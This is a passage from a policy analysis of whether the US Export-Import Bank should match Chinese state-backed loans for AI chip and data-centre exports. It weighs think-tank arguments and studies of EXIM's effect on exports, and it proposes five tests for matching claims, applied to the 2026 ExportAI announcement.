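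Supporters of matching can answer that credit matters more for data centres than for phones because data centres cost far more up front, and that a government which waits for proof of a Chinese loan will often act too late. This is a good argument for preparing to match but a weaker one for lending now, because the America First Policy Institute accepts that China makes very few AI chips and that exporting them leaves fewer to use at home. While China's chip shortage lasts, American companies can win many early buyers without cheap loans.

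### Matching to bargain for common limits

A government can also match a rival's subsidies in the hope of ending them on both sides, as the US Treasury tried to do with its War Chest in the 1980s. Riley (2026), in *Congress Should Review Export-Import Bank Mission Creep*, shares that goal. He works for the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, and told a Senate committee that ending export subsidies would help prevent abuses by China and reduce the risk to taxpayers. He did not recommend matching, but it could help end those subsidies. China has little reason to limit its loans if no competitor can match them, and would have more reason if American negotiators could offer to close a competing fund in return.

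American Affairs also calls its $300 billion ceiling a "war chest" meant to send a signal to competitors. But it argues that the bank should be free of common limits, whereas the Treasury used its fund to obtain them.

The poor record of negotiations with China is a serious objection. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress and takes no side, Congress directed the president in 2012 to negotiate large cuts in subsidised export finance, with the possible goal of eliminating it by December 2025. That date has passed, and the talks that included China stopped in 2020, partly over how much lenders should disclose. A National Review article claims that decades of negotiations have produced nothing. That claim overlooks the Arrangement and the tied-aid rules, although the United States reached those agreements with allies, not China.

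If a shortage of chips limits China's AI exports more than a shortage of credit does, China would gain little from a cap on American loans and might ask for looser export controls instead. The dispute over disclosure suggests that the two governments could start more modestly, by telling each other about large AI loans before a buyer signs. Each could then check claims about the other's offers, and neither would have to lend less.

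### Leaving the leader to compete without help

Veronique de Rugy of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, thinks EXIM's China programme addresses a problem exporters don't have. In National Review's *Congress Rewards Mediocrity* (2026), she writes that "financing was never the bottleneck", and that the main worry about AI is too much private capital for too few viable projects. In its first five years the programme lent $5.9 billion, or 22% of the $27 billion that Congress wanted EXIM to reserve for it.

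De Rugy also objects to how EXIM reports its costs. EXIM's projected $16 billion of lending appears to earn the government $600 million under federal budget rules, but costs it $200 million once market risk is counted. That cost is about 1.3% of the amount lent, compared with 12.8% for the ministry's loan. If EXIM regularly had to match loans like the ministry's, each dollar it lent would cost taxpayers about ten times as much.

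Low lending doesn't clearly show that exporters can do without credit. De Rugy herself reports that companies in the programme's target industries often went to the Department of Energy, which offered finance with fewer conditions. They evidently wanted public money, but not on EXIM's terms. Lending has also picked up. The Congressional Research Service attributes about $2 billion of EXIM's approvals in the 2025 financial year to the programme, or 23.5% of the total, compared with an average of $1.2 billion a year in the first five years. And investors who compete to fund data centres in Texas may still refuse to lend to a ministry in a poor country.

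The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, raised a similar doubt soon after Trump's 2025 order on AI exports. Its *Promoting the Stack* (2025) calculates that EXIM and the DFC could not greatly increase the finance available to American companies even if they put all their spare capacity into AI. The paper then asks why the technology industry needs the government's help to sell its products. It tentatively answers that companies may neglect poorer countries, where they would earn little but the government sees diplomatic value. This could justify a subsidy whether or not China offered one, so it isn't a reason to match China's.

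### Agreeing with allies before matching

If Japan, South Korea and the United States each offer the ministry better loan terms to beat the others, all three offer more than they need to, even if China never bids. Allies could avoid this by agreeing on terms first.

America and its allies already cooperate on supplies. The America First Policy Institute describes Pax Silica, a State Department initiative that began in late 2025 to secure the minerals and other inputs that AI needs. More than 20 countries, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, have signed its declaration. The institute also wants joint controls on sales of chipmaking equipment to China, but it doesn't propose joint limits on export loans. Smaller allies would gain the most from such limits. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, estimates in *Chips, subsidies, security, and great power competition* (2023) that in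 2019 American subsidies to industry were nine times as large as Australia's and European subsidies were 32 times as large.

Allies also compete with each other, which makes agreement difficult. The America First Policy Institute itself calls Taiwan's near-monopoly on making AI chips "troubling" for American business, although Taiwan takes part in Pax Silica. The American export programme favours American hardware, so an excluded allied supplier has little reason to ask its own government to limit subsidies. Consulting allies also takes time, and a buyer with a Chinese offer may not wait.

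Governments could save time by deciding in advance which of them will finance which parts of a data centre. The Arrangement already lets its participants agree on terms for a single project. But if Congress allowed EXIM to ignore the Arrangement, as American Affairs recommends, Article 17 would let every other participant match EXIM's terms. American loans designed to beat China could then start a lending contest with Germany or Japan.

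### How much EXIM's lending adds to exports

EXIM's support for exporters fell by 84% during the shutdown. Weaker demand abroad did not cause the fall, so economists can compare exporters that had relied on EXIM with those that had not. They have reached very different estimates.

Matray, Müller and colleagues (2025) found in *EXIM's Exit* that each dollar of lost EXIM support cut American exports by about $4.50. They compared products EXIM had supported with products it had not, and with the same products sold by other rich countries in the same markets. A dollar of credit can support several dollars of exports because an exporter typically needs only 20 to 25 cents of working capital for each dollar it sells. Listed companies that had used EXIM lost 12% of their revenue relative to other exporters. The 18% figure in The National's *US Exim Bank faces December renewal deadline* (2026) appears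 to come from an early version of this study.

The losses fell mainly on companies that were short of credit and on sales to countries where contracts are hard to enforce. Companies that gained little from extra capital barely changed their investment, which suggests that EXIM's help had partly been a windfall for them.

Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Who Benefits from the Export-Import Bank Aid?*, studied Boeing, EXIM's largest beneficiary. In 2014 EXIM guaranteed loans for about 12% of Boeing's commercial aircraft sales. After the guarantees stopped, airlines that already flew Boeing jets became no less likely to order them, relative to airlines that flew none. Private lenders replaced much of the lost financing.

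But airlines differed widely from this average. Airlines in developing countries became about 30% less likely to choose Boeing, and demand from airlines with little cash fell by 69%. Airlines in rich countries did not respond, although they had received about half of EXIM's support. Benmelech and Monteiro estimate that moving this support to airlines in poorer countries would have raised Boeing's orders by 16%.

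Benmelech and Monteiro also doubt the larger estimates of Matray and colleagues. The average exporter in an earlier version of that study received support worth 5% of its sales, so Benmelech and Monteiro think losing it should not have reduced the exporter's sales by as much as 17%. This objection is weaker if a dollar of credit supports four or five dollars of sales. Matray and colleagues also get the same results when they leave Boeing out. But the two studies agree that public credit has the most effect where private credit is scarce.

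*Does Public Financing Support Increase Exports?* studied the same shutdown and reached a much lower estimate of 56 cents per dollar. It compared each affected industry with a weighted combination of other industries that had followed a similar path. The America First Policy Institute cites only the $4.50 estimate. If DFC investments worked like EXIM loans, the institute's proposed $75 billion would add about $338 billion of exports at the higher estimate and $42 billion, less than the amount lent, at the lower one.

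*Does the US EXIM Bank Really Promote US Exports?* (Agarwal and Wang, 2016) is the most direct test of whether EXIM helps exporters against subsidised rivals. Agarwal and Wang analysed American exports to 226 countries in 94 industries from 2007 to 2013. They found no general effect of EXIM's support on exports, and no evidence that it worked by offsetting competition from foreign export credit agencies. The support did seem to help outside aerospace. But this method could miss a real benefit if EXIM tends to lend where sales are hardest to make, so the shutdown gives better evidence on exports in general.

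None of these studies covers AI, and the Boeing result may understate how much credit matters for AI hardware. Banks like to lend against aircraft because they can repossess and resell them. Benmelech and Monteiro warn that losing public credit could do more harm in industries with weaker collateral or shorter-lived products, and AI chips lose value quickly. Financing could easily decide a sale when the buyer has few other lenders. EXIM recently guaranteed $66 million for American exports to a data centre in Côte d'Ivoire, where the buyer probably has fewer other lenders than a rich Gulf fund would.

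### Tracing lost AI sales to foreign finance

American Affairs asserts that offers with state-backed capital and faster execution have repeatedly beaten offers with better engineering. Financing and speed are separate explanations, and a cheaper American loan would not help if the buyer cared mainly about speed. The article also says that foreign export credit agencies took contracts from American exporters during EXIM's 2015 lapse, but it gives no examples.

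American officials have pointed to causes other than loans. According to IAPS, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that foreign governments struggle to make sense of the many products American technology companies sell, while Chinese companies offer complete packages that are easy to understand. The American catalogue of AI packages could solve that problem without a subsidy.

A buyer could isolate the effect of financing by asking each bidder for two offers, one in cash and one with a loan. If the ministry preferred the American system at the cash price but chose Huawei because of its loan, the loan would be a likely cause of the lost sale. No public record from an AI contract allows this comparison. Even with detailed data on individual aircraft orders, economists needed a four-year shutdown to estimate the effect of credit.

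In its launch statement for ExportAI, EXIM calls American companies "by far the dominant players" in exports of AI hardware, which undermines the idea that they need help everywhere. The America First Policy Institute reports that American chip companies hold about half of the world market and make roughly three-quarters of their sales abroad. EXIM supports less than 1% of American exports, so most of these foreign sales probably went ahead without its help.

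Market leadership doesn't help a buyer who can't borrow, though, and a leading country can still lose an industry, as happened with solar panels. Both points favour keeping public credit available for buyers that private lenders turn away, but they don't justify cheap loans to customers who would buy American chips anyway.

### Five tests for a matching claim

These disputes and the existing rules suggest five tests for a matching claim. Three of them, on the rival's offer, its official backing and its terms, follow the OECD Arrangement's matching procedure. The fourth is whether the buyer would otherwise go elsewhere, and the Boeing study shows why that matters. The fifth is whether the support has a time limit. Even an American Affairs article calling for far more lending proposes that EXIM's new strategic powers expire after seven to ten years. The table applies the tests to EXIM's ExportAI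 announcement of May 2026.

| Test | Evidence that would pass | What EXIM's announcement contains |
|---|---|---|
| A documented offer | A dated bid or loan offer | Unnamed "competitors" |
| Official backing | Proof that a state lender or insurer supports the offer | No foreign lender |
| Comparable terms | The price, interest rate, length and currency of both offers | "Potentially billions" of finance, with no terms |
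| A buyer who would switch | Few other lenders, or bids with and without finance | No buyer, and a statement that American firms dominate |
| An end date | Support that ends with the contract or when the rival withdraws | None |

ExportAI fails all five tests as a matching claim. EXIM could fairly object that most of this evidence should come with each loan application, not at the programme's launch. But even then, the law doesn't require this evidence from AI exporters, so an AI loan could fail every test and still be lawful. Only applicants outside the programme's listed industries must show that they face Chinese competition, according to the Congressional Research Service.

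The Chinese competition that Reuters described before the launch was also hard to match with a loan. Alper and Nellis, in *Trump administration seeks to supercharge US AI exports with billions in financing* (2026), pointed to DeepSeek's release of a free model designed for Huawei's chips. Cheaper credit for American servers might still win over a buyer considering Huawei's hardware, but the announcement makes more sense as an attempt to extend an American lead than as a response to a foreign subsidy.

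EXIM could ask AI exporters for the same evidence of Chinese competition that it requires in other industries. Some exporters with genuine claims would struggle to provide it because Chinese lenders keep their terms secret. EXIM could accept a confidential statement from the buyer in those cases and require repayment on ordinary terms if the statement proved false.

Congress can ask for better evidence when it considers EXIM's budget for 2027. EXIM wants $200 million to support its lending programmes, up from $20 million in 2026. It says it needs the money partly because foreign agencies, especially Chinese-backed ones, lend below market rates in strategic industries. If EXIM has seen such loan offers for AI exports, it could show them to Congress in confidence before the vote.
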